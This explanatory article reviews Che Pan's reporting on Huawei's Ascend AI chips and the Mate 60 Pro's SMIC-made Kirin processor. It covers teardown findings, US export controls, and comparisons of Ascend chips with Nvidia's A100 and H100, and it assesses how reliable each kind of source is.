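# Che Pan's reporting on Huawei's Ascend AI chips and the Mate 60 Pro

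## The reporter, the chips and the US sanctions

Che Pan is a journalist who covers China's semiconductor and artificial intelligence (AI) industries. He worked for the South China Morning Post (the Post), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, from 2020 to early 2025, and has since written for the news agency Reuters. Much of his work is about Huawei, a Chinese company that makes phones and telecommunications equipment and also designs chips. Huawei's Ascend processors are China's most prominent alternative to AI chips from Nvidia, the American market leader. The company's Mate 60 Pro phone drew worldwide attention in 2023 because a Chinese factory had made its main processor, the Kirin 9000s, despite US sanctions.

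Huawei said very little about these chips for years. It announced its plans for AI processors in 2018, and after the United States sanctioned it in 2019, it kept its plans to itself until September 2025, when Goh and Che reported its first long-term timetable in *China's Huawei hypes up chip and computing power plans*. Until then, outsiders had to rely on leaks, other companies' paperwork and laboratories that took the products apart.

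### Career and bylines

Che covered the Chinese economy at Caixin, a Beijing business news publisher, before he joined the Post. His author feed at the Post lists fifty articles published between 12 September 2024 and 30 January 2025, forty of them under his name alone. The last is about a manufacturing advance at CXMT, China's leading producer of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. His byline is also confirmed on the Reuters story he wrote with Brenda Goh. The feed does not go back to 2023 or early 2024, so attributing any article from those months to him, including the Post's first stories about the Mate 60 Pro, requires checking the byline on the article itself.

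Che Pan's byline appeared at Reuters from April 2025, and the latest confirmed one is from September 2025. Other outlets reprint Reuters' 2026 chip stories without the reporters' names, so it is unclear whether he still works there.

### What the stories rest on

Many of the articles start from a teardown, in which engineers take a product apart to identify its components and who made them. The engineers usually work for TechInsights, a research firm in Ottawa. Based on its reports, Che wrote that Huawei's Mate 70 Pro phone contained South Korean memory, that the processor in the Mate 70 series was not a major redesign, and that an Ascend 910B contained silicon from TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips others design). This is the strongest evidence he uses, since another laboratory can buy the same product and repeat the work. But engineers examining one chip cannot tell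 how many more exist, what share of the production run failed, or when and through whom Huawei obtained a part. A dozen news stories about a finding may also rely on one examination by one firm.

Che relies on unnamed sources for plans and confidential dealings, though he normally says how many. Two told him in September 2024 that Huawei had sent samples of its Ascend 910C to Chinese server companies. Only one told him, that November, that TSMC would stop making advanced AI chips for mainland clients. Readers cannot check such claims when they appear, but they can check some later. On 28 November 2024 Che wrote that a coming round of US sanctions would cover roughly 200 Chinese companies; four days later the US Commerce Department blacklisted 140. On 12 December he wrote that Washington would issue a rule by the end of the month against Chinese purchases of AI chips through third countries.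 On 3 January he moved the likely date to President Biden's last week in office, and the rule came out on 13 January. Two cases are a small sample, but in both the sources had the substance right and a number or a date wrong, so it seems sensible to allow for similar errors in claims from his other unnamed sources.

The analysts Che quotes by name mostly interpret the news. Arisa Liu, a researcher at a Taiwanese institute, told him that US sanctions on Chinese chips had "proven to be porous", which is Liu's judgement rather than Che's. Such analysts can explain why a finding might matter, but they seldom have direct knowledge of Huawei's production. A forecast, such as one of weak Mate 70 sales, remains an opinion until the sales figures are published.

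Company filings are reliable for specific facts, such as the US$2.17 billion in revenue that SMIC, China's largest foundry, reported for the third quarter of 2024. But companies also word them to calm investors. When the US blacklisted Empyrean, a Beijing developer of chip-design software, in December 2024, the company called the impact "generally controllable". A week later it ceded control to its largest state-owned shareholder, as Che reported from another filing. Huawei has no listed shares, so it discloses much less than either company.

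### Who owns the Post

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, bought the South China Morning Post in 2016 and owned it throughout Che's time there. The Post's articles about Alibaba routinely state the connection. The connection also matters for chip coverage, because Alibaba buys Nvidia's chips, makes its own and competes with Huawei in cloud services. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that the US government approved 75,000 advanced American AI chips for Alibaba in the six months to May 2026. In January 2026 the Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that Alibaba's own AI chips had reached the 100,000 mark, ahead of a local rival, Cambricon.

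These interests conflict, so it is hard to say how they would bias a story about Ascend, if at all. Che's bylined articles include both welcome news for Huawei, such as the 910C samples, and unwelcome news, such as the modest Mate 70 processor. The ownership is a better reason for caution about sourced stories that report which Chinese companies are buying whose chips, because Alibaba may be involved in the events they describe.

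### From design to packaged processor

A chip designer, such as Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, lays out the circuits in specialised software. It then has the finished design made into a prototype for testing, a step called tape-out. In mass production, a foundry uses light to print the circuit patterns in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer, which is then cut into individual pieces called dies. A packaging company mounts one or more dies on a base with electrical connections, usually beside stacks of memory if the chip is an AI processor. Server makers buy the whole package, which may contain dies from different factories.

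Manufacturers label generations of chipmaking in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer generation with more transistors in the same area. The 7-nanometre process is the important one for Huawei. The most advanced machines for printing chip patterns use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and their only seller, ASML of the Netherlands, is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips with ASML's older immersion machines instead. Analysts say its yield, the number of good chips from each wafer, has remained weak, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters story. Yield affects cost and supply because a foundry that discards half its chips needs twice as many wafers for the same output. The same story cites four unnamed people who said a second Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, was preparing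 a 7-nanometre process, and three of them said Huawei was helping.

AI developers need chips with parallel processing and fast memory as well as small transistors. Training a model consists largely of multiplying very large tables of numbers, and a graphics processing unit (GPU) can carry out thousands of those multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies, supplies the numbers quickly enough to keep the processor busy. Ascend processors do the same work as GPUs but are technically custom AI chips. In *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip*, Cao (2026) reported for the Post that China's technology giants now favour custom designs over general GPUs.

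Large models also need more computing power than one chip can supply, so engineers link many chips together. The links have to be fast, or the chips sit idle until data arrives from other chips. A company that cannot buy the best foreign chips can partly make up the difference by linking a larger number of weaker ones. Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said its largest linked systems can support up to one million processors, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

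Finally, developers program Nvidia's chips through a software platform called CUDA, and Ascend chips through Huawei's CANN. Switching means rewriting and retesting code, so a company with years of work in CUDA has a reason to stay with Nvidia even if another chip has equally good specifications.

Huawei released the Ascend 910, the first Ascend processor for training large models, in August 2019. Li and Meng covered the launch for the Post in *Huawei unveils new AI chip aimed at growing its share*, presenting it as a bid for the cloud market by a company already under a US trade ban. Huawei's press release called the chip the "world's most powerful AI processor". TSMC made the 910 on a 7-nanometre process, so Huawei depended on a foreign foundry for the chip just as Washington was looking for ways to cut the company off. Huawei followed the 910 with the 910B, the 910C and the 950.

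### The US measures, 2019 to 2024

Training and running advanced AI takes large numbers of chips that very few companies can make, and a government can block chip shipments far more easily than the spread of software or ideas. The Biden administration restricted sales to China on that reasoning. According to AsiaOne, it feared the chips would "supercharge China's military" and erode the American lead in AI.

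The measures against Huawei are older than that concern. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending American technology to listed organisations without a licence. The US government described Huawei as a national security risk, which Huawei denies. The listing left a large gap, because TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan.

The department closed the gap in May 2020 by requiring foundries anywhere in the world to get a US licence to make Huawei-designed chips if they used American equipment or software, as every advanced foundry does. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and made its last shipments that September. Huawei had lost the manufacturer of both its Kirin phone processors and the Ascend 910, and had to find one inside China or rely on existing stock.

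On 7 October 2022 the department issued new export controls that targeted China as a whole rather than one company. They barred the sale to China of chips that exceeded set limits on both computing performance and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. They also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Because the ban covered only chips that exceeded both limits, Nvidia produced the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, versions of its best processors that exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

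The revision of 17 October 2023 removed the link-speed test. It set limits based on a chip's total computing performance and its performance relative to silicon area, so that companies could not avoid them by selling smaller chips for buyers to combine. The A800 and H800 fell under the new limits, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. The department also blacklisted several Chinese chip designers. Dawn reported that one of them, Biren, soon lost access to TSMC.

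Other governments have added their own controls. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring licences to sell two older ASML immersion machines to China, and Che reported on industry insiders' worries about the change.

Che described the US measures of 2 December 2024 as "the third escalation in three years". They covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three categories of software, and put 140 more Chinese organisations on the Entity List. They also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for which China then depended heavily on South Korea. Che had reported a week earlier that such a restriction was coming and that Chinese AI chip designers had no domestic substitute for HBM. The US left CXMT off the Entity List, although the company makes DRAM and was the natural candidate to make HBM in China. Che's sources attributed the omission to opposition from Japan. Goh and Che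 reported that by September 2025 Huawei was telling customers it had its own HBM.

### Nvidia's sales to China since 2025

The Trump administration tightened these controls in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20, then loosened them that summer by letting sales resume. By then Beijing was also obstructing sales. In September Goh and Che reported, citing the Financial Times and a source of their own, that Chinese authorities had ordered leading technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips.

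In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. A January 2026 rule had officials review licence applications case by case, subject to extra security conditions, instead of refusing them by default. According to figures that a congressional committee released in November 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million advanced chips to China between December and May, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, including some from Nvidia's American rival AMD.

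Few of them seem to have arrived. A Commerce official testified in July that there had been "very few" shipments, AsiaOne reported, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China. Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong that month because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained under US export controls, but intermediaries offered servers containing them in mainland China for more than 20 million yuan each.

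Chinese companies could also use advanced chips by renting time on them in data centres abroad. Washington issued a rule restricting this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) reported that data centres anywhere in the world now need a US licence to supply large volumes of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, according to Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from*. Industry insiders told Yicai Global that the damage will depend on how strictly the US enforces the rule and whether Chinese manufacturers have enough capacity to fill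 the gap.

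## The Mate 60 Pro and its Chinese-made chip

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro online in China on 29 August 2023 for 6,999 yuan (US$958), without advance notice or advertising. It issued no press release and gave buyers no chip specifications, Xie reported in the Post article *China, the US and the dangers of a war of words*. Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, whose department enforces the export controls, was visiting China at the time.

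Huawei did not mention 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, either. Sanctions had kept the company out of the 5G phone market, and one of its executives had told customers they would have to wait for the US government to license the chips. Chinese users soon noticed that the new phone was as fast as a 5G model. TechInsights tested the phone and confirmed in *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro* that it could use 5G.

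### What TechInsights found

TechInsights published its first findings on 4 September, after about a day's work on the phone. The main chip, the Kirin 9000s, is a system-on-chip, a single piece of silicon that holds the general processor, the modem and most of the phone's other electronics. TechInsights measured the die at 107 mm², 2% larger than the earlier Kirin 9000.

The engineers then measured the distances at which the chip's smallest structures repeat, including the transistor gates, the silicon fins that the gates wrap around and the lowest layers of metal wiring. These structures were finer than on SMIC's 14-nanometre process and coarser than on the 5-nanometre chips TechInsights had examined, so the firm concluded that the chip had 7-nanometre features. It used other identifying marks to attribute the chip to SMIC and identified the process as N+2, SMIC's second-generation 7-nanometre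 process. According to TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, it was the most advanced process without EUV that the firm had seen a Chinese foundry use commercially for a full system-on-chip.

### Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV

SMIC's machines print chip patterns by shining deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a patterned plate called a mask. The light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. At the longer wavelength, the machines cannot print the most closely spaced lines of a 7-nanometre chip in one exposure, so SMIC has to form them in several steps.

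In SMIC's later N+3 process, for example, the mask prints lines 128 nanometres apart. Engineers coat the sides of each line with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two thin walls for each line, spaced 64 nanometres apart. They repeat the procedure on those walls to reduce the spacing to 32 nanometres, then etch the pattern into the silicon. The method is not a Chinese invention. TSMC brought out its first 7-nanometre chip in 2018, a year before it used EUV, so the surprise in 2023 was that SMIC could do the same under sanctions.

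Each repetition adds processing steps and machine time, and a small error in an early step carries through to the finished lines. Tilly Zhang, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, told the Post that making such small features with DUV was "not usually considered commercially sensible" but was technically possible.

Outsiders did not know SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 600 dies of 107 mm², so twelve million phones would take about 20,000 wafers if every die worked and 40,000 if half did. TechInsights put the cost of the Kirin 9000s at $66.83 in its *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 BRA-AL00 Smartphone*, which Huawei could absorb in a phone selling for nearly $1,000. In *China's next chip battle is for the bottom line*, Hamlin wrote that it was much less clear whether Chinese companies could make such chips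 profitably in large numbers. She thought a lasting victory would require them to manage without serious government funding.

### The dispute over who made it

In September 2023, the Post carried several rival explanations for the chip. *Tech war: top Chinese chip maker SMIC under the spotlight* (Perez, Butts and Zhang, 2023) reported TechInsights' attribution to SMIC alongside two alternatives. A longer article later that month, *Huawei's 5G smartphone comeback, with advanced chip wrapped in secrecy*, added another. Che's byline is not confirmed on any of the Post's 2023 articles about the phone, and several are by colleagues.

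Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, a Tokyo firm, had done its own teardown. Its chief executive, Minatake Mitchell Kashio, believed SMIC had made the chip on its 14-nanometre process, using special techniques to bring performance close to 7-nanometre grade. Performance is weak evidence, because a good design can make up for an older process. TechInsights measured the chip's structures and found them finer than SMIC's 14-nanometre work. A second laboratory, run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, later found that N+2's built-in memory cells were much larger than those on other companies' 7-nanometre processes, which may partly explain the disagreement. Despite this weakness, N+2 was probably a real 7-nanometre process.

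Edison Lee, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, argued that Huawei had probably made the chip itself with technology and equipment bought from SMIC. SMIC had said it had stopped developing N+2, and Lee thought it would not risk more sanctions on its much larger business in older chips. He accepted TechInsights' comparison of the chip with SMIC's chips as "technically sound", but said it did not legally prove that SMIC had made it.

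Lee was right that a teardown identifies a chip's process more reliably than it identifies the factory's owner. According to Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of SemiAnalysis's work, SMIC has since licensed N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, so a die with SMIC's structure could now come from another company's plant. But Lee had no direct evidence that this had happened in 2023. The Post's reporters noted, in an article reprinted by Malaysia's The Star (2023), that there were no public reports of Huawei buying advanced equipment from SMIC. The closest support was an allegation the month before that Huawei was building secret chip plants under other companies' names.

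Zhang also raised the possibility that Huawei had stockpiled the chips before the sanctions took effect. This account is the easiest to reject, because TSMC made Huawei's advanced chips in those years, whereas TechInsights found SMIC's features on the die. A stockpile also could not explain the newer Kirin designs that followed.

SMIC remains the most likely manufacturer, although neither it nor Huawei confirmed this. The manufacturer's identity mattered legally because making Huawei's chips required a US licence. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the Post that a violation by SMIC would be "very difficult to prove".

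### Reactions in China and Washington

Chinese state media declared victory before TechInsights published anything. The nationalist tabloid Global Times wrote that "extreme suppression by the US has failed", and the state broadcaster CCTV reported that more than 10,000 of the phone's components were Chinese, without naming a supplier. Customers queued at Huawei's usually quiet shops. The government said little, and some teardown articles disappeared from Chinese social media.

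The analysts in the Post's *Tech war: Huawei helps China to win 'symbolic' victory*, another article without a confirmed byline, were more restrained. Zhang called the phone "embarrassing for the US Department of Commerce" because its chip exceeded the limits Washington had tried to impose on Chinese manufacturing. But she also thought that the chip was a few years behind the best available, and that the success was symbolic and would not change the course of China's technology sector under sanctions.

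Global Voices (2023) reported that TechInsights also found memory and storage chips from SK Hynix, a South Korean manufacturer, in the phone. SK Hynix denied having done business with Huawei since the US blacklisted the company, and opened an investigation into how its chips had got there.

Lawmakers in Washington called for an inquiry into SMIC. Dan Hutcheson, the vice-chair of TechInsights, expected even tighter restrictions, while Triolo thought the Biden administration would hesitate because it was trying to improve relations with Beijing. The administration did tighten its chip controls that October, but in late November it was still deciding how to respond to SMIC's work with Huawei, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The Justice Department was looking into whether the American company Applied Materials had sent SMIC hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment through South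 Korea without licences. Fortune (2024) reported that by April 2024 Washington was pressing allies to stop servicing equipment in Chinese chip factories. SMIC already owned the machines it needed for N+2, so withdrawing maintenance was one of the few ways left to interfere with them.

The publicity also carried a risk for China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argued that having a 7-nanometre chip might keep the country's leaders from accepting how long full independence would take, perhaps 15 years. It added that Huawei and SMIC had a strong interest in persuading those leaders to keep paying for the most advanced manufacturing.

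### Sales against the forecast

Kuo Ming-chi, an analyst at TF International Securities, expected Huawei to sell at least 12 million Mate 60 Pros in the first 12 months, up from 2.5 million for the Mate 50 Pro. There seems to be no public sales figure for the Mate 60 Pro alone. The research firm Canalys counted 10.8 million Huawei phones across all models in the third quarter of 2024, according to Fortune (2024). At that rate Huawei would ship more than 40 million phones a year, so Kuo's forecast is plausible but unproven.

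Huawei's recovery at home was stronger than some analysts had expected. In *Huawei's Mate 60 Pro will help it take lost ground in China*, Deng and Butts reported for the Post that Counterpoint, a market research firm, thought Huawei might return to China's top four brands by the end of 2023 but did not expect it to reach first place quickly. Gordon (2024) reported in *Huawei shrugs off U.S. sanctions to take top place* that Huawei was the country's best-selling brand in the first two weeks of 2024. Huawei led the market for a full quarter in mid-2025, with 18.1% of shipments.

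The caution about foreign markets proved more accurate. In April 2024, TechInsights expected Huawei to take only about 5% of the world market that year, which would make it the eighth-largest vendor.

### Whether it was a breakthrough

News agencies called the Kirin 9000s a breakthrough within a week of the launch, and the Post put the word in quotation marks. Savov and Wu later wrote that the chip was much more advanced than US officials had thought possible. But one chip was not enough to show whether SMIC could supply chips for millions of phones or improve its process, and Huawei's later phones are better evidence of that. An unnamed industry expert at Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, told the Post that many in the industry doubted SMIC could produce 7-nanometre chips at scale.

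| Phone | Launch | Processor | SMIC process, according to teardowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate 60 Pro | August 2023 | Kirin 9000s | N+2 |
| Pura 70 Ultra | April 2024 | Kirin 9010 | N+2 |
| Mate 70 Pro+ | November 2024 | Kirin 9020 | N+2 |
| Mate 80 Pro Max | November 2025 | Kirin 9030 Pro | N+3 |
| Mate 90 Pro Max | October 2026 | Kirin 9050 Pro | N+3 and N+2, stacked |

The Pura 70 partly resolved the question of scale, since Huawei was now using N+2 chips in a second flagship line. Hutcheson judged the Pura 70's processor only "slightly better" than the Kirin 9000s, according to the Post's *Huawei's Pura 70 smartphone contains new 7-nm HiSilicon chip* (2024).

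Che's confirmed reporting on the phones covers the Mate 70. On 30 October 2024 he wrote, citing local media and a supply-chain source, that Huawei would launch it the following month, and it did. On 1 December he reported that analysts expected it to sell less well than the Mate 60, partly because of its processor, although Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, had called the series "the most powerful Mate phones in history". On 12 December he reported TechInsights' finding that the Kirin 9020 was "not a major redesign".

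The finding contradicted rumours that Huawei would move to a 5-nanometre chip. Savov and Wu (2024) reported in *Huawei's new Mate 70 phone shows its chip advances are stalling* that the new die was 15% larger than its predecessor and had a rearranged layout, but that SMIC had made it on the same process. A TechInsights analyst told them the chip would still be slower and use more power than a design on TSMC's 2019 process. LaPedus reported in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* that similar claims about a Huawei laptop in 2025 also turned out to be wrong.

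On 26 December Che reported that a Mate 70 Pro contained 12 gigabytes of working memory and 512 gigabytes of storage, both from SK Hynix. TechInsights had found the same amounts from the same supplier in the Mate 60, so Huawei had not replaced these parts in more than a year. Huawei has since made some progress. SemiAnalysis found working memory from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT in a 16-gigabyte phone from the Mate 80 generation.

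SMIC's process advanced in late 2025. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) identified N+3 and described its performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology". Lee's *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (2026), in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, rated the process lower, calling it 7-nanometre-class.

SemiAnalysis's measurements favour the lower estimate. It calculated 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process. Matching the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process would require about 138 million. James (2026) reported in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* that one spacing in N+3's wiring is tighter than on 18A, Intel's much newer process, but that N+3's overall density is 38% lower. Intel can use wider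 spacing there because it supplies power from the back of the chip.

Power consumption is a bigger weakness than density. According to Huxiu's summary, the Kirin 9030's main core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's small energy-saving cores does 20% more work in a standard test while drawing 1 watt. SMIC has made real progress since 2023, but "breakthrough" is misleading if it suggests that Huawei's phone chips have caught up.

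In 2026, Huawei stacked two dies in the Kirin 9050 Pro. The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open, and Bùi described the result in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. Most of the computing circuits are on an N+3 die, with memory and connections on an N+2 die bonded to it. Shorter wires between the two reduce delays and should allow the chip to run at a lower voltage. Huawei claims an effective density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, about 55% more than the 155 million it gives for the previous chip. It counts transistors differently from SemiAnalysis, which puts the previous chip at 113.4 million.

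The investment research firm Bernstein estimated that the new design cut Apple's lead in phone chips from about four years to three, Ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Bernstein also warned about heat and yield. Each die measures about 121 mm², so one phone now uses more than twice as much silicon as the Mate 60 Pro.

Huawei still would not say who manufactures the chip. Before the launch, Yu told reporters that Chinese factories still relied on DUV machines and that advanced capacity was "very limited", according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). He said the phone chips compete with Huawei's Ascend processors for that capacity.

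## Ascend chips as a replacement for Nvidia's

A few days before the Mate 60 Pro went on sale in August 2023, iFlytek's founder and chairman, Liu Qingfeng, told a business forum in Shenzhen that Huawei's GPU was already as capable as Nvidia's A100. iFlytek is a Chinese developer of voice recognition and AI models. The A100 had been the leading AI chip in 2020, and the US government had barred its sale to China in October 2022.

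As Li (2023) reported in *Huawei's GPU capability is already the same as that of Nvidia A100*, Liu said developers had previously trained their models on Nvidia's chips and could do only minor training on others. He said iFlytek and Huawei had "basically solved this problem". Li's article gives no test results. Liu knew Huawei's chip well, but he had a reason to praise it, because US sanctions had kept iFlytek from buying advanced American chips since 2019.

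By November, news agencies were describing the Ascend 910B as Huawei's main rival to the A100. TechCentral's *Huawei is gearing up to take on Nvidia in AI chips* (2023) carried a report that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had placed a large order. Chinese media put the order at 1,600 chips, which Zhang (2024), in *Does NVIDIA Have a Future in China?*, called "pretty small". By comparison, Microsoft had reportedly ordered 150,000 of Nvidia's newer H100s in 2023.

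The Post examined the claim in early 2024 in *Huawei's AI chip capabilities under intense scrutiny*, though Che's byline on it is not confirmed. The article reported that "some industry participants" thought the 910B matched the A100 in computing power, and that SemiAnalysis thought it could compete. Huawei had said nothing publicly about the chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had named Huawei as a potential rival and said it could build very large systems by combining many chips, even with inferior manufacturing.

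### Computing power on paper

Engineers compare AI chips by peak computing power, measured in TFLOPS, or trillions of calculations per second. Huawei has never published specifications for the 910B chip itself, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), which relies on an outside estimate of 353 to 399 TFLOPS. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worked out its own figures from technical documents for the chips and for more than 20 server products.

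The claim that Huawei's 910B equals Nvidia's A100 is almost exactly right for one version of the 910B and wrong for the rest. A chip's peak speed is the number of calculations each core performs per clock cycle, multiplied by the number of cores and the clock speed. CSET calculated that each 910B core performs 8,704 calculations per cycle. The 910B3 has 20 active cores running at 1.8 billion cycles per second, which gives 313 TFLOPS, compared with 312 for the A100. But Huawei sold at least four versions of the 910B, ranging from about 280 to 400 TFLOPS, and the slowest also had half the memory of the others.

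The total also depends partly on which units Huawei counts. Each core has a matrix unit, which handles most AI computation, and two smaller vector units for simpler operations. Huawei left the vector units out of the peak figure for the original Ascend 910 but included them for the 910B. *Ascend to Science* (2026) counts only the matrix units and puts a 20-core 910B at 295 TFLOPS, slightly below the A100's figure.

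The new way of counting also makes the 910B look like a bigger advance on the 910 than it was. The best 910 had a stated peak of 320 TFLOPS and the best 910B had 400. Of the 80 gained, CSET attributes 40 to a faster clock, 20 to the extra vector unit in each core and 20 to the new way of counting. If Huawei had counted the 910's vector units too, that chip would have scored 340, so the real improvement was about 18%, whereas Nvidia roughly tripled its peak between the A100 and the H100.

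CSET's analysis still puts the best 910B ahead of the A100 on paper, but it also shows that such a comparison proves little. The 910 had already matched the A100 on paper, and CSET found that it fell short in practice.

### Training in practice

A chip reaches its peak performance only if every unit has work to do in every cycle. In real training, some units sit idle because they are waiting for data or because the software is poorly adapted to the chip.

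Huawei's own claim about training was more modest than Liu's. In June 2024 Wang Tao, an executive at a Huawei innovation centre in Jiangsu province, told the Post that the 910B delivered 80% of the A100's performance in some tests of training large language models and beat the A100 by 20% in some other tests. Silicon UK repeated the interview under the headline *Huawei Claims AI Chip Equals Nvidia*, and TrendForce did so under *Huawei's Self-developed AI Chip Challenges NVIDIA* (2024).

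Liu himself gave much lower figures in 2025. He said that at the end of 2024 the 910B trained models at 25% of the efficiency of Nvidia's A800, the version of the A100 with slower links to other chips, and that iFlytek had since raised this to 73%. That improvement cuts the number of Ascend chips needed to do the work of one A800 from four to about 1.4. Jiang reports in *iFlytek says using local chips in AI models extends development time* that Liu also admitted using Chinese chips could add three months to a model's development.

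These numbers are hard to reconcile with Liu's August 2023 statement, unless he meant peak computing power. They also conflict with Wang's 80% figure, though a supplier's chosen test may be much easier than a customer's whole training job. Liu's later account deserves more weight because admitting a delay was against his interest, but the 73% is still iFlytek's own measurement.

### CUDA and CANN

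The rise from 25% to 73% happened on the same chip model, so most of it presumably came from better software. Users had already found the 910 and its successors unsatisfactory and mainly blamed the software, according to a Financial Times report cited in XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*.

Nvidia's CUDA includes code tuned over years for the operations AI models use, and other companies build tools on top of it. When a developer moves a model to Ascend, Huawei's CANN has to supply an equivalent for each operation. If one is missing or slow, an engineer has to write or tune it by hand. The Post reported that CUDA had about two million registered developers in early 2024, far more than CANN. Brian Colello, a Morningstar analyst, told the Post that "CUDA is sticky" and that Huawei and its partners would have to build something comparable.

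Some customers could use Ascend chips without having to move any CUDA code. In *Huawei races to fill void left by Nvidia in China* (2024), Che described how the 910B was spreading through "AI boxes", machines that come with chips, industry-specific algorithms and trained models already installed. The manufacturer of the box had already done the adaptation. Huawei said it had 40 hardware partners, 1,600 software partners and 2,900 AI applications for Ascend. It would not disclose how many chips it had sold, and the number of partners is little indication of how much the chips were used.

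### What a 910B cost

An unnamed person told the Post that a training server with eight 910B cards cost around 1.5 million yuan (US$208,395). That works out to about 187,500 yuan (US$26,000) per card, but each card must have cost less, since the server's price also covered its ordinary processors, memory, networking and casing.

The same person said A100 servers cost roughly as much on the black market. Both prices reflected scarcity. Smuggled A100s carried a premium, and a distributor described the supply of 910Bs as "really tight". At equal prices, even with the 73% efficiency that iFlytek later reported, a buyer would have paid about 37% more to do the same amount of training on 910Bs as on A100s. But the 910B was legal, and its manufacturer was willing to support it.

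### Conflicting advice to buyers

Two articles Che published a week apart in October 2024 seem to contradict each other. On 7 October he reported, citing two sources, that Chinese authorities had informally advised companies to choose domestic AI chips over Nvidia's, although there was no official ban on Nvidia's H20. On 14 October he reported that a government-backed think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, had recommended Nvidia's chips to data centres because switching to domestic ones was expensive. The academy suggested the A100 and H100 "if the conditions allow", and the H20 or domestic chips for data centres with limited needs.

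Both can be true because the advice served different purposes. The authorities wanted China to have its own suppliers, which need customers in order to improve. The think tank was considering the costs to an individual data centre, which would pay for the switch but get only a small part of the national benefit. Officials would have had little reason to press companies to buy Chinese chips if those chips had already been cheaper. The think tank's advice was also hard to follow, since the United States had banned sales of the A100 and H100 to China two years earlier.

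The official position became firmer after that. On 3 December 2024, Che, Xinmei Shen and Coco Feng reported that four state-backed industry bodies had urged their members to be cautious about buying American chips. Nine months later, the authorities ordered leading technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, Che and Goh reported for Reuters.

### The Ascend 910C

Huawei's next chip, the 910C, combined two dies in one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the dies as identical and joined by a fast connection, with eight stacks of memory in the package. The design let Huawei offer a much more powerful processor without a better manufacturing process, but each processor used two large dies. Tech.co's *New Huawei AI Chip Ships to Chinese Customers as Soon as May* reported that the 910C had twice the computing power and memory of the 910B.

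CSET noticed that the documents first listed 50 cores for the 910C and later 24, and suggested that manufacturing problems had forced Huawei to cut the specifications. The CloudMatrix384 paper gives 24 cores for each die, so it seems more likely that the documents switched from describing the whole package to describing one die.

The Wall Street Journal reported on the 910C on 13 August 2024, before Che's article of 29 September. According to Nomad76's summary, *Huawei Reportedly Developing New Ascend 910C AI Chip*, the Journal found that ByteDance, Baidu and China Mobile had received samples and that Huawei had told customers the chip could match the H100. Che added that Huawei had sent samples to large server companies for hardware testing and configuration. This was a sign of progress towards a commercial product, since most customers buy complete servers.

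| Chip | Peak computing power (TFLOPS) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | CSET |
| Ascend 910 | up to 320 | CSET |
| Ascend 910B | about 280 to 400 | CSET |
| Ascend 910C | about 758 (two dies, matrix units only) | *Ascend to Science* |
| Nvidia H100 | 989.5 | CSET |

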